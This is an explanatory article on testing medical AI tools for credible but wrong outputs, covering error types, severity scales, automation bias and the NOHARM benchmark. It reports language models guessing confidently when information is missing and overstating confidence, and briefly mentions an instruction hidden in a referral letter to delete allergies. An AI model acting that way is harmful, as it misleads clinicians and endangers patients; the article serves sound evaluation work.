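# Testing Medical AI for Plausible but Wrong Clinical Outputs

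## What is a plausible but wrong clinical output, and why does it need its own tests?

A clinical AI tool is software that uses a learned model to produce a diagnosis, recommendation, risk score, note or advice for use in care. A *plausible error* is an output from such a tool that is clinically wrong or incomplete, that its intended user finds credible, and that did not result from an attack on the software.

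In an invented example, a woman sees her family doctor about a sore throat and mentions near the end of the visit that penicillin once gave her hives. An AI scribe (software that turns the recorded conversation into a draft note) produces a note with the right complaint, the right examination findings and a sensible plan, but with "no known allergies" under allergies. Nothing else in the note contradicts that entry, and the same phrase is correct in many other notes. The doctor can catch the mistake only by remembering the remark or checking the recording.

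If the scribe had filled the allergy field with garbled text, the doctor would have noticed and fixed it in seconds. An error caused by an attacker, such as someone who hides an instruction in a referral letter telling the software to delete allergies, is a matter for security testing. The distinction is less clear when the input is false but nobody meant to mislead the tool, as when a patient misremembers a dose. A wrong answer that follows still counts as a plausible error, because clinics get that kind of input every day.

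Credibility also depends on the reader. Kim, Jeong and colleagues point out in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, a March 2025 preprint, that wrong medical text often uses the correct vocabulary and seems to follow a coherent logic, so experts have a better chance of catching it than patients do. They study *hallucination*, meaning content stated as fact that neither the patient's record nor the medical evidence supports. Plausible errors include many hallucinations, but they also include omissions, such as when a summary leaves out a new blood clot even though every sentence in it is true.

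### The tools, and what a wrong output looks like in each

*Aligning Clinical Needs and AI Capabilities* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers and hospitals are applying language models throughout care, from triage before a visit to documentation and follow-up. Older prediction and imaging tools work alongside them. The errors in this table are illustrations.

| Tool | What it produces | A plausible error |
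|---|---|---|
| Risk score | A probability or risk band, calculated from record data | "Low risk" for a patient who is about to deteriorate |
| Image reader | A label, a highlighted region or a draft report | "No fracture" on a film with a hairline fracture |
| Scribe | A draft note from a recorded visit | "No known allergies" after the patient reported one |
| Question-answering assistant | An answer to a clinician's question | The usual adult dose for a patient whose kidneys require less |
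| Patient chatbot | Advice in everyday language | Rest and fluids for symptoms that need an ambulance |

A risk score or an image label gives the reader very little to check. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes the typical failure, in which a normally reliable system is given a case unlike those it was trained on but still confidently predicts a low risk of cancer, and a busy clinician stops looking for alternatives. Text gives the reader more to check, but it also has more places for mistakes. In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, a May 2026 study of models including GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok, the errors included omitting new clots in a vein. In another case, after the researchers added the patient's age and clinical history to the input, a model described a rib fracture that the radiology report did not confirm. A reader might believe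 this error because a fracture was a reasonable guess for such a patient.

### Why language models produce fluent errors

A language model first learns the statistical patterns of a very large body of text. This initial training does not compare sentences with a patient's chart. In use, the model continues the text it is given with words that are likely to come next.

It would be natural to blame false statements in the training text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that errors would arise even if that text were free of them. They compare two tasks, producing a valid statement and judging whether a given statement is valid. The second is in a sense easier, so a model that would do badly at judging must also do badly at producing. Their bound is

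error rate of the model ≥ 2 × (error rate at judging validity) − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid statements, |E| the number of plausible wrong ones, and δ a measure of miscalibration that they argue is small after the first stage of training. Birthdays are their example. No pattern connects a person with a date, and each person has one right date against 364 wrong ones, so the subtracted terms nearly vanish. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model fresh from this first stage should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

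Medicine presumably has many facts of this kind, such as the dose adjustment for a rare disease, though the theorem does not give an error rate for any finished clinical product. The theorem also explains less about the scribe, since the allergy was in the recording and the error was in carrying it over. Kalai and colleagues attribute the errors to fitting a model to the distribution of language, regardless of how it produces the words. They warn against the popular explanation that these systems are "merely autocomplete", since people also speak one word at a time.

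Developers train the model further after this stage, partly to reduce such errors. Test scoring matters here because most benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. If benchmarks deducted a point for a wrong answer, the same guess would lose 0.6 points on average. Kalai and colleagues argue that optimising for the usual scoring produces models that guess.

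Models behave this way in medical tests when information is missing. *CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) replaced the correct option in multiple-choice questions with one such as "None of the Above". On difficult real-world cases from the medical journal JAMA, with three wrong options remaining, GPT-5.2 chose "None of the Above" about half the time and a wrong diagnosis or treatment the other half. It chose the replacement far less often when that option read "I don't know" (25% of cases) or "I need assistance" (20%).

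Multiple-choice questions don't closely resemble a consultation, so free-text results are more useful here. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) tested four models on 50 medical conversations from HealthBench, a public test set, after deleting the second half of the user's last message. A safe reply would point out the gap, ask a question or hedge. Claude Opus 4.8 instead gave a confident, definitive answer in 8% of cases, Grok 4.3 in 21%, GPT-5.5 in 30% and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 33%, as scored by language models from the other companies. The same four models answered 92% to 96% of ordinary exam questions correctly. The sample is small, and the rates depend on the scorer. A strict clinician accepted fewer of the replies than any of the scoring models did, which suggests that the true rates are higher. Some of the shortened messages were still answerable, though,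 and a direct answer to those was not an error.

The tone of an answer is a poor guide to whether it is right. Training is again part of the cause, because the people who rate answers often prefer confident, fluent ones to hedged ones, as *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes. Researchers have mostly measured this by asking models for a confidence figure, which is only a stand-in for tone. In *Performance of the Large Language Models on the Chinese National Nurse Licensure* (November 2025), GPT-4o gave a confidence of 8 or higher for 67 of its 71 wrong answers. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (August 2025) found that models including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1-70b stated confidence above 80% whether they were right or wrong. Both studies tested older models. In the second, the probabilities that the models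 internally assigned to their answers tended to be higher for the right ones, but a doctor reading a draft note sees neither those probabilities nor a stated confidence.

### Why a better tool can get less checking

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated output without enough checking. The standard definition, by Mosier and colleagues and quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, includes both overlooking a problem because the system failed to flag it and following the system's bad advice. The effect is older than language models. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment with prescribing software in which correct alerts reduced prescribing errors and incorrect alerts increased them.

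A more reliable system's errors can be harder to catch. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* summarises research in which people caught more of a system's failures when the system failed more often, though still fewer than people doing the job by hand. Rarity alone may account for some of this. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports that people sorting images missed a larger share of their targets when targets were scarce, as errors are in a good scribe's notes.

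People may check an AI's work more carefully after seeing it fail, though perhaps not for long. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a small study of people supervising AI agents outside medicine, participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects that immediately followed a visible failure. When one correct task came in between, they resolved 1 of 11. The size of the drop is very uncertain because there were so few defects.

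A more accurate tool may be more or less safe, depending on how many of its errors users catch. Suppose, with invented figures, that scribe A makes 50 serious errors in 1,000 notes and its users, who have learned to be wary, catch 40, so 10 get through. Scribe B makes only 20 in the same number of notes, but its users trust it and catch 6, so 14 get through. If they caught 12, only 8 would get through, and B would be safer. A clinic therefore can't choose between the two scribes on accuracy figures alone.

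People depend more on automation as it becomes more reliable, but *Transparent systems, opaque results* cites research in which they depended on it less than its reliability warranted. A clinician who overrides a correct warning can also harm a patient, so a test that rewards only suspicion would measure the wrong thing.

### What researchers have been testing instead

Exam-style benchmarks mostly miss these errors because they include the right answer among the options and supply all the information needed to find it. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined 53 medical benchmarks and found a wide gap between them and clinical practice. The benchmarks also generally neglected robustness (whether performance holds up when the input changes) and whether models recognise uncertainty. In medicine, the input changes that matter are often mundane. *Prompt-Induced Output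 Variability and Structured-Output Integrity in Local Open Large Language Models* (May 2026) notes that a different word order or a more urgent tone may shift a recommendation even though the clinical facts stay the same.

Robustness studies should fill the gap, but so far they do so only partly. Chang, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) searched the literature up to September 2025 for their review in the *Journal of Medical Systems*, *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, and found 33 studies that met their criteria. Of these, 49% used misleading prompts, which contain confusing, incomplete or contradictory information, and 39% used adversarial prompts, which are designed to exploit a weakness in the model. Some studies used both. Only 11 studies (33%) tested situations that a practising clinician could plausibly bring to the tool, while 19 did not and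 three were mixed.

A prompt can mislead a model without any intent to deceive. A count from the review's table shows that 8 of the 16 studies with misleading prompts qualified as clinically plausible, compared with 1 of the 13 with adversarial prompts, and that one also used misleading prompts. Of the 19 implausible studies, 15 failed because the test depended on an intent to deceive, such as asking a model to explain why a wrong exam answer is right. Chang and colleagues do not call such tests useless. Attacks happen, and worst cases are worth knowing, but the results are weak evidence about ordinary clinics, where nobody is trying to break the software.

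Only two studies removed parts of the prompt, and the reviewers judged both unrealistic. A real chart shows a gap as "unknown" or "not documented", rarely as a blanked-out word. Afrasyab's later experiment has a similar weakness. Of the 33 shortened messages he audited, 24 broke off mid-word, and a visibly broken message may itself prompt a model to ask for the rest.

The 33% figure comes from two physicians' judgements on a three-way scale that the reviewers call preliminary. The reviewers also excluded studies of pure summarising and note-writing, so their review does not cover cases like the scribe and the missing allergy, although documentation is one of the main uses of these models.

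### From error to harm

Four things have to happen before a plausible error injures someone. The tool errs, the reader misses it, the reader acts on it, and the patient comes to harm. In the invented case, the scribe drops the allergy, the doctor signs the note, the doctor relies on the note at a later visit and prescribes a penicillin, and the woman has a reaction. Acting on an error can also mean leaving something undone, such as a scan that a reassuring risk score seemed to make unnecessary. As a probability,

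P(harm) = P(tool errs) × P(reader misses it, given an error) × P(reader acts on it, given a miss) × P(patient comes to harm, given that action)

Each factor depends on the ones before it, so a tester cannot measure them on unrelated cases and multiply the results. The errors that readers miss may well be of a different kind from the errors they catch.

Automated readings of heart tracings provide a real example from before language models. *Black Box Warning*, a 2023 article on AI in infectious disease consultation, cites a study of readings that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and in 10% of cases patients received unnecessary drugs to control the rhythm or prevent clots. Drugs that prevent clots can cause bleeding, so these errors could have harmed patients.

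A benchmark measures only the first factor. To learn about the second and third, testers have to show outputs with known errors to the people who would use them and record what they do. The fourth requires following patients or having clinicians judge the likely consequences. With a patient chatbot, the reader is also the patient, and there may be no clinician to stop the error.

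## Which kinds of error should a test look for, and how is their seriousness graded?

Testers have to decide what counts as an error before they start counting. A reviewer who checks only whether each sentence of a summary is true will miss anything the summary leaves out. Similarly, reviewers won't record how many unnecessary medical tests the tool recommended if the scoring sheet has no place for them.

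There is no standard list of errors to test for. Ferreira and Rosa (2026), in *Large language models in healthcare*, reviewed 78 studies and concluded that researchers do not yet apply standardised evaluation methods consistently. Error rates from two studies are therefore hard to compare unless both teams counted the same kinds of error.

Errors fall into two broad groups, errors of commission (recommending or recording something inappropriate or false) and errors of omission (leaving out something that safe care requires). A test should cover both, partly because omissions made up most of the severe errors in *First, do NOHARM* (2025). Finer categories depend on the tool's job. *MedErrBench* (2026), a test of error detection in three languages, sorts errors by medical content, so mistaking a heart attack for acid reflux is a diagnosis error and misplacing the pancreas within the abdomen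 is an anatomy error. *ClinicalMC* (2026) tests clinical decision-making, and its categories include unnecessary tests and treatments and failure to notice small but important changes, such as a slight shift in a laboratory result.

### Errors in generated notes

*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) divides scribes' hallucinations into four kinds. A fabrication has no basis in the conversation, such as a chest X-ray in the plan when nobody mentioned one. A negation reverses a clinically relevant fact, as in the scribe's "no known allergies" entry. In a causality error, the model supplies a cause by itself. For example, a patient mentions a cough and a new blood pressure tablet, and the note attributes the cough to the tablet although the doctor never made the link. A contextual error mixes unrelated topics, such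 as listing diabetes as the patient's own condition when she was talking about her mother.

They sort omissions by the kind of information missing. This can be the current problem (such as chest pain on the stairs), the background of past illnesses, medication, allergies and family history (such as an earlier stroke), or the explanation and plan (such as advice to come back if the fever lasts). They also grade every hallucination or omission as major or minor. A *major error* is one that could change the patient's diagnosis or management if left uncorrected.

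The team tested one model, GPT-4-32k-0613, a version of GPT-4 from June 2023, on transcripts of mock primary care consultations. They tried 18 configurations, mostly different prompts and workflows, on 25 transcripts each, producing 450 transcript-note pairs. Fifty doctors annotated the pairs for £5 a note, after training and a qualifying questionnaire. Two doctors read each pair. They marked a sentence in the note as a hallucination if the transcript did not support it, and a clinically relevant sentence in the transcript as an omission if the note left it out. A senior clinician with more than 20 years' experience settled disagreements.

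Of the 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 (1.47%) contained hallucinations, and 84 of these (44%) were major. Fabrications made up 43% of the hallucinations, negations about 30%, contextual errors 17% and causality errors 10%. Major hallucinations were most common in the plan, which often contains direct instructions for colleagues or patients. The doctors marked 1,712 of the 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%) as omissions, and 286 of these (16.7%) were major.

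The two headline rates have different denominators, since hallucinations are given as a share of note sentences and omissions as a share of transcript sentences. The average note had about 0.4 hallucinated sentences and 3.8 omitted ones. Asgari and colleagues infer that hallucinations are more likely to lead to harm, because a hallucination was much more likely than an omission to be major. That is a fair inference about a single error, but the 450 notes together had 286 major omissions and 84 major hallucinations. The gap may be smaller if facts are counted instead of sentences, because leaving out one fact that took three sentences to discuss could count as three omissions.

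These averages don't describe any particular product. With one of the better prompts, the 25 notes contained 1 major hallucination and 10 major omissions. When the model first had to break the transcript into a list of facts, there were 25 major hallucinations and 47 major omissions. The pooled material apparently also includes notes written by clinicians, since they wrote the notes in one of the listed experiments.

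Asgari and colleagues all worked for Tortus AI, whose product supplied the starting prompts. They report that their best configurations made fewer errors than human note-takers, who made 1 error and 4 omissions per note in an earlier study. But they counted only major errors for their configurations, while the human count was not limited to major errors. With minor omissions included, the prompt with 10 major omissions left out 84 sentences in 25 notes, or 3.4 per note, which is still below the human figure of 4 but by a much smaller margin.

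### Sorting by cause, by check or by several dimensions

Kim and colleagues start from a wider definition, under which any misleading medical content is a medical hallucination. They group hallucinations into five clusters, based on both their causes and how they appear:

- Factual errors, such as the wrong antidote for a poisoning.
- Outdated references, such as a treatment from a guideline that has since changed.
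- Spurious correlations, in which a model merges or misreads data. The rib fracture in the radiology study would fit here.
- Fabricated sources or guidelines, such as a trial that nobody ran.
- Incomplete chains of reasoning, such as settling on pneumonia without considering a clot in the lung.

Knowing what caused an error helps a developer choose a remedy, because newer reference documents might fix an outdated dose but not a faulty inference. But a scorer usually can't see the cause. A wrong dose looks the same whether the model learned it from an old guideline or made it up, so two scorers could reasonably put it in different clusters.

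The categories in Pan, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, correspond to separate checks on an answer. The study is an exercise in red-teaming, which means deliberately probing a system for failures. A language model (OpenAI's o3) performs each check with its own instructions, and GPT-4o coordinates them. The seven categories, with an illustration of each, are:

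- False or outdated medical facts: a maximum daily dose that is twice the real one.
- Incorrect or invented citations: a real journal, but no such article.
- Faulty reasoning: kidney results quoted correctly, followed by a conclusion that they contradict.
- Neglected, distorted or invented context: advice that ignores a pregnancy mentioned in the question.
- Unsafe recommendations: ibuprofen for a patient with a bleeding stomach ulcer.
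- Failure to follow instructions: a page of text for a user who asked for one sentence.
- Other inaccuracies: Pan and colleagues' own example is confusing gender with biological sex.

The 15 models tested for hallucinations included GPT-4o, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in versions from August 2024 to June 2025. False or outdated facts were the most common problem. The questions came from a set on which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had already failed, so the frequencies are weak evidence of how often these errors occur in ordinary use.

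These categories overlap. An answer that recommends a drug harmful in pregnancy to a woman who has said she is pregnant both neglects the context and is unsafe. *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations* (2025), which sorted 7,010 model mistakes, notes that the same mistake could belong in several of its categories. If scorers may choose only one label, the totals depend partly on which label they consider first. Another difficulty is that "unsafe recommendation" describes the consequence of an error, while most of the other labels describe what went wrong.

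*LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients* (Pakull, Bender and colleagues, 2026) avoids that difficulty by scoring each error on three separate dimensions. A molecular tumour board is a group of specialists who recommend cancer treatment based on the genetic changes in a patient's tumour. The researchers used language models to turn the technical records of the board at a hospital in Essen, Germany, into letters for patients.

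Their scheme classifies each error by type, scope and severity. The types are factual, omission, noise (unnecessary or misleading content) and language. An error is internal if it concerns the patient's own record and external if it concerns general medical knowledge, so naming the wrong drug is an internal factual error and wrongly defining a biomarker is an external one. An error is minor if it affects only wording or style, major if it impairs understanding or distorts a key fact but is unlikely to cause direct harm, and critical if it could harm the patient. One critical error makes the whole letter unacceptable for use.

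### When an addition is not an error

Pakull and colleagues added the scope dimension because they disagreed with earlier schemes, including Asgari and colleagues'. Those schemes treat anything absent from the source as an error. In a patient letter, that rule would penalise the explanations that make the letter useful. For example, a tumour board has no reason to write down what a mutation is, but a patient may not understand the letter without that explanation.

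The table applies both sets of definitions to the same invented outputs.

| Output | Under Asgari and colleagues | Under Pakull and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| "No known allergies" for a patient who reported hives from penicillin | Hallucination (negation), major | Factual, internal, critical |
| No mention of that allergy at all | Omission, major | Omission, internal, critical |
| A correct explanation of a genetic test, absent from the source | Hallucination (fabrication), probably minor | No error |
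| A wrong explanation of the test, absent from the source | Hallucination (fabrication), major if it could change care | Factual, external, major if it distorts a key fact |
| No explanation of the test, either in the source or in the letter | No error | Omission, external, major if the patient can't follow the letter |

Both schemes treat the allergy errors in much the same way, although they define "major" differently. They differ more in how they treat explanations. Under the note-taking scheme, a letter that explains nothing would score better than one that explains everything correctly.

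The strict rule makes sense for a clinical note because a note records what happened in a visit. "Lungs clear" is a false record if the doctor never listened to the chest, even if the patient's lungs were clear. Causality errors are similar, because a note that adds an unstated cause attributes to the doctor a judgement they didn't express. A patient leaflet, however, may exist to explain causes, so the scoring rule has to follow the purpose of the document.

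Allowing additions makes scoring harder, because reviewers can't check them against the source and need medical knowledge to judge them. It also leaves room for more errors. In the Essen study, Llama-3.3-70B wrote letters for 25 cases twice, once from instructions alone and once with an expert-written example in the prompt. With the example, external errors rose from 12% to 37% of all non-language errors. The model also copied some content from the example into the letters, including a recommendation for a drug not indicated for the patient.

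A reasonable compromise is to accept an addition only if it is correct, general and useful to the reader. "This test looks for changes in the tumour's genes" would pass. "Your scan probably showed the same thing" is a claim about the patient, so it would fail unless the record supported it. The unconfirmed rib fracture would fail for the same reason.

### Grading how serious an error is

The simplest way to grade an error is to judge whether it could change care, which is how Asgari and colleagues separate major errors from minor ones. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) used almost the same test. An automated grader had flagged 78 of 1,664 answers from Llama-3.1-70B as wrong, and a breast cancer specialist reviewed those 78 against the patient records. The specialist could classify each as a clinically significant error, an insignificant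 error, or correct.

Grading an error by whether it would change the patient's management needs relatively little information. Farrow, Li and colleagues adopted this method in *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) because actual harm is difficult to judge without a full patient history. But the method is crude, since an unnecessary blood test and a fatal overdose both count as changes.

Harm scales separate those two cases. The World Health Organization (WHO) scale has five levels: none, mild, moderate, severe and death. "None" means the patient had no symptoms and needed no treatment, while "severe" covers outcomes such as lasting major harm or the need for a life-saving intervention. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) notes that such scales grade observed outcomes, whereas others, such as Dean and Barber's scale for medication errors, grade the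 potential harm of an error whose outcome is unknown. For example, if a nurse intercepts a tenfold overdose, the observed harm is none, but the potential harm may be death.

Most tests of AI have no observed outcome, so raters must imagine one. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), clinicians used the WHO levels to rate deliberately wrong next steps in 61 published cases, with one clinician rating each case. Such a rating is an informed guess about what would happen, and it depends on who else the rater assumes would check the decision. Testers should write these assumptions down, because otherwise one rater may assume that the pharmacist always catches a wrong dose while another assumes that nobody does.

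For major errors, Asgari and colleagues add a risk assessment modelled on the one used for medical devices. They grade the consequence on five levels, partly by how many people it affects, so one death is "major" and several are "catastrophic". (On this scale, "major" no longer means a possible change in management.) They then combine the consequence with a likelihood, which ranges from under 1% to over 90%. The number of patients matters for software because the same fault can recur wherever the tool runs.

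Experts can rate the appropriateness of a treatment plan, which is useful because a plan is sometimes poor without containing any single identifiable error. In the RAND/UCLA method, an established procedure for clinical decisions, they judge whether the expected benefits of an option outweigh its harms. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* adapts this judgement into a four-point scale for whole plans. The scale suits questions with several acceptable answers, where comparison with one reference answer would penalise good alternatives. But a low score doesn't identify what the developer should fix, so the tester still needs the error types.

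Testers should therefore record type and severity in separate fields. In the tool that Kim and colleagues built for doctors, the reader highlights a passage and selects the kind of hallucination from one menu and the risk level from another. A fabricated mention of a vitamin tablet and a fabricated prescription for a blood thinner would then have the same type but different risk levels.

The Essen results show that a plain count of errors can miss changes in their seriousness and type. When the researchers added the example to the prompt, the median number of errors per letter rose only from 2 to 2.5. But the number of letters with at least one critical error doubled, from 5 to 10 out of 25, and factual errors replaced language errors as the most common type. With so few letters, none of these differences was statistically significant, but a hospital choosing between the prompts would want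 to know about the critical errors.

Combining severity grades into one score can hide the same information. Pakull and colleagues also calculated a weighted total, with 1 point for a minor error, 2 for a major one and 3 for a critical one. On that scale, three awkward phrases count as much as one dangerous recommendation. Their other measure, the share of letters with at least one critical error, is easier to interpret and closer to the decision a clinic has to make.

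### Errors that clinicians grade differently

Clinicians disagree about which errors matter, even with a simple definition. Farrow and colleagues planted 13 types of error in otherwise unchanged answers and asked 12 reviewers (doctors, medical students, physiotherapists and a pharmacist) whether each error would change diagnosis or management. Two reviewers independently judged each of 117 answers. Reviewers said "yes" in 80.3% of the judgements, and the two assigned to each answer agreed in 81 cases (69.2%).

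These figures imply that both reviewers said "yes" for 76 answers, both said "no" for 5, and they split on 36. So when one reviewer considered an error unimportant, the other usually did not. Agreement on "no" was unlikely in this sample, because an automated check had already discarded planted errors that seemed too trivial to affect care. Still, one reviewer's judgment that an error is minor would be weak evidence that it is harmless. The disagreement was concentrated in four of the 13 error types.

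Their list includes overconfidence, with "the condition is definitely cancer" as an example. The diagnosis may turn out to be right, but the error is claiming certainty too early. A doctor who would order a biopsy anyway might call the error minor, while another might worry that a colleague would skip the biopsy. The sentence can also cause a patient who reads it weeks of distress without changing any treatment. The consequence scale from Asgari and colleagues includes psychological trauma, but a rater who considers only clinical management would miss it.

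Over-triage, or advising more urgent care than the patient needs, is hard to grade for another reason. If a chatbot sends someone with a tension headache to an emergency department, the advice changes management, so it is a major error by that criterion. On the WHO scale it may count as no harm or mild harm, since the patient probably goes home after a long wait. Neither grade includes the burden on other patients in the queue.

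The right grade also depends on the disease. *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage*, a September 2026 study, compared a language model with intensive care specialists at predicting a dangerous loss of blood supply after a brain haemorrhage. The model less often gave a "low risk" rating to patients who went on to have the complication. But it also gave fewer "low risk" ratings to patients who stayed well, and it was no better than the specialists at telling the two groups apart. More false alarms may be acceptable in intensive care, where staff are already watching the patient closely, but the same tendency in a public chatbot could send thousands of healthy people to hospital. A test should count over-triage and *under-triage* (advising less urgent care than the patient's condition needs) separately, so that a tool can't look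 safer just by raising more alarms.

Some apparent errors remain unclear even after review. In *Large Language Models for Distress Rating in Korean Psycho-Oncology Interviews*, another September 2026 study, models rated cancer patients' symptoms from interviews. A clinician reviewed every case in which a model's rating and the original clinicians' rating fell on opposite sides of the cut-off. The reviewer classed 29% of these mismatches as ambiguous for Claude 3.5, 33% for Gemini 2.5 and 39% for GPT-4o. If the only options had been "right" and "wrong", all of these ambiguous cases would have counted as model errors. Testers can add an "ambiguous" category and report the error rate with and without those cases.

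## How are test cases made to resemble ordinary clinical work?

In an invented exam question, a 58-year-old man has crushing chest pain. The question gives his blood pressure, medication and heart tracing findings, then lists five possible next steps, one of which is right. A doctor in an emergency department has to collect those facts and then do several things within minutes, such as giving aspirin, calling the team that opens blocked arteries and asking about blood thinners. The doctor could forget any of these steps, but the exam question can't detect that because it asks for only one.

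Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, note that researchers like licensing exams because they are standardised, easy to obtain and easy to score. They object that exam questions misrepresent clinical reasoning, in which facts arrive over time and doctors have to act before they are certain. The difference seems to matter, because the 21 models they tested did worst when asked for a list of possible diagnoses at the start. The models did best when asked for the final diagnosis after all the findings were in, a task closer to a typical exam question.

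Another weakness of public questions is that a model may have seen them in training. Rao and colleagues could not rule this out for their own cases, which came from a public website.

Testers can make test cases more like ordinary clinical work by starting with real cases. They can then reword those cases, leave out facts, or add the kinds of mistakes people make in charts.

### Real cases: the NOHARM benchmark

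*First, do NOHARM* uses electronic consultations, in which a primary care doctor sends a specialist a question and the specialist answers from the record without seeing the patient. Doctors now ask AI tools similar questions. The latest version, from July 2026, contains 100 such cases and 1,000 variants.

The research team started with 16,399 consultations at Stanford Health Care and kept the 4,356 that were recent and had a specialist's reply. Three physicians picked 149 candidates with enough detail and clinical significance, spread over ten specialties. Specialists then reviewed each candidate, and a single rejection excluded it. The final set has ten cases per specialty.

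To list what a doctor might plausibly do in each case, the team asked eight language models for appropriate and inappropriate recommendations. The models produced 17,278 suggestions, and merging duplicates left 4,249 actions, or about 42 per case. For a simple urinary infection, the list would include a urine test and a standard antibiotic, but also an unnecessary scan and an opioid for the pain.

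Three physicians from a panel of 29 independently rated each action, for a total of 12,747 ratings. Their nine-point scale combines the RAND/UCLA method with the WHO levels of harm. It covers harm from taking an inappropriate action and from leaving out an appropriate one. An error counts as severe only if all three raters considered it severe. Otherwise, it counts as moderate or lower. This rule probably makes the severe-error rates conservative.

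The tool being tested writes a plan in free text, and a language model matches the plan to the list of actions. The scores are versions of two standard measures, precision and recall:

precision = weight of the appropriate actions recommended ÷ weight of all listed actions recommended

recall = weight of the appropriate actions recommended ÷ weight of all appropriate actions for the case

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

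Errors of commission lower precision, and errors of omission lower recall. An action's weight depends on the harm that getting it wrong could cause: 1 for mild, 8 for moderate and 24 for severe. Actions the raters considered uncertain get one-third weighting. A partly correct recommendation, such as the right drug at a different dose, gets half credit.

Suppose a case has four appropriate actions. Omitting the first could cause severe harm (weight 24), omitting the second could cause moderate harm (weight 8), and omitting either of the other two could cause mild harm (weight 1 each), for a total weight of 34. A plan that omits only the first action has a recall of 10/34, or 0.29. If it recommends nothing inappropriate, its precision is 1 and its F1 is 0.45. Without the weights, the same plan would have a recall of 3/4 and a fairly high F1 of 0.86, despite omitting the most important action.

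The team tried a range of weights and chose the lowest ones that kept the ranking of the models stable, so the weights don't mean that one severe error is as bad as 24 mild ones. Half credit for a different dose may be generous, since a tenfold overdose is a classic plausible error. The benchmark would penalise the overdose properly only if it were listed as a harmful action.

### What NOHARM found

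The team tested 45 language models and four retrieval-based clinical tools (language models that look up documents and answer from them), mostly in May and June 2026. The main results cover 20 of the models and all four tools. Depending on the system, 2.9% to 24.6% of cases contained at least one error that could cause severe harm. More than 80% of these severe errors were omissions.

For comparison, the team scored an imaginary adviser who recommends doing nothing in every case. This adviser could cause severe harm in 37% of cases. Even the worst system did better, with a rate about two-thirds as high.

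One case shows how a severe error can be believable. A 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a serious reaction five days after an infusion of nivolumab, a cancer drug that acts through the immune system. She turned blue, and her blood pressure and heart rate became unstable. She wanted to continue treatment, and her next dose was due in two weeks. GPT-5.5 recommended cancelling that dose, consulting her oncologist and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended going ahead with a slower infusion, preventive drugs and close monitoring. The researchers present Gemini's answer as the weaker one, but a busy doctor might well accept it because it respects the patient's wishes and includes sensible-sounding precautions.

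The four retrieval-based tools had the lowest error rates, with no statistically significant differences among them. As a group, they also scored higher than the four best general models. When the prompt asked for complete recommendations, the general models improved and the retrieval-based tools got worse, so some of the general models' omissions seem to reflect short answers more than missing knowledge.

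The version a doctor uses may also perform differently from the one researchers reach through a programming interface. When the team typed the 100 original cases into several clinical products by hand, the scores were lower than the automated scores wherever both were available. The two rounds were run at slightly different times, which may explain part of the difference, but a clinic should still test the product as its staff will use it.

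### What changed from the December 2025 version, and what the numbers mean

The December 2025 version used the same 100 cases and ratings, but it did not include the 1,000 variants and had two retrieval-based tools instead of four. It compared models with ten internists on 30 of the cases. The new version includes a randomised study of 101 physicians, with and without AI help.

The scoring is also different. The earlier version combined three measures:

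- Safety, which fell to zero for a case as soon as the plan contained one severe error.
- Completeness, the share of cases in which a model made every highly appropriate recommendation.
- Restraint, the share of recommendations that were clearly appropriate and not of uncertain value.

The new F1 score gives partial credit within a case, so a reader can't compare scores across the two versions.

One useful finding from the older analysis is that safety was highest at moderate levels of restraint and fell on either side. Models that recommended very little tended to leave out something necessary. Prompting GPT-5 to be less restrained improved its safety, but the same change made Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was already less restrained, less safe. A developer who tries to make a tool safer by having it recommend less could therefore make it more dangerous.

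All of these figures measure potential harm, because nobody carried out the recommendations. A rate of 24.6% does not mean that a quarter of patients would have been injured, and the NOHARM team warns against reading its rates as event rates in real care.

The cases are mostly low-urgency problems that puzzled a primary care doctor, so the results may not apply to hospital wards or routine visits. The specialists edited 61% of the cases, adjusting the recommendations or adding missing details. These edits make the scoring fairer but remove some of the untidiness that real cases are supposed to provide. Language models from 2025 or earlier supplied the list of possible actions, so a newer model could make an unusual mistake that isn't on it.

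The team released 30% of the cases and kept the other 70% private, which helps with the problem of test cases ending up in training data. To see what cheating would look like, they gave one model the public answers and trained another on them. Both scored almost perfectly on the public cases but not on the private ones. None of the evaluated systems showed that pattern.

### Rewording a case without changing the answer

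A *perturbation test* changes details that should not alter the correct answer and checks whether the output changes. In NOHARM, physicians chose ten such changes for each case. Every model did worse on the variants, but the performance of the retrieval-based tools dropped less than that of the general models.

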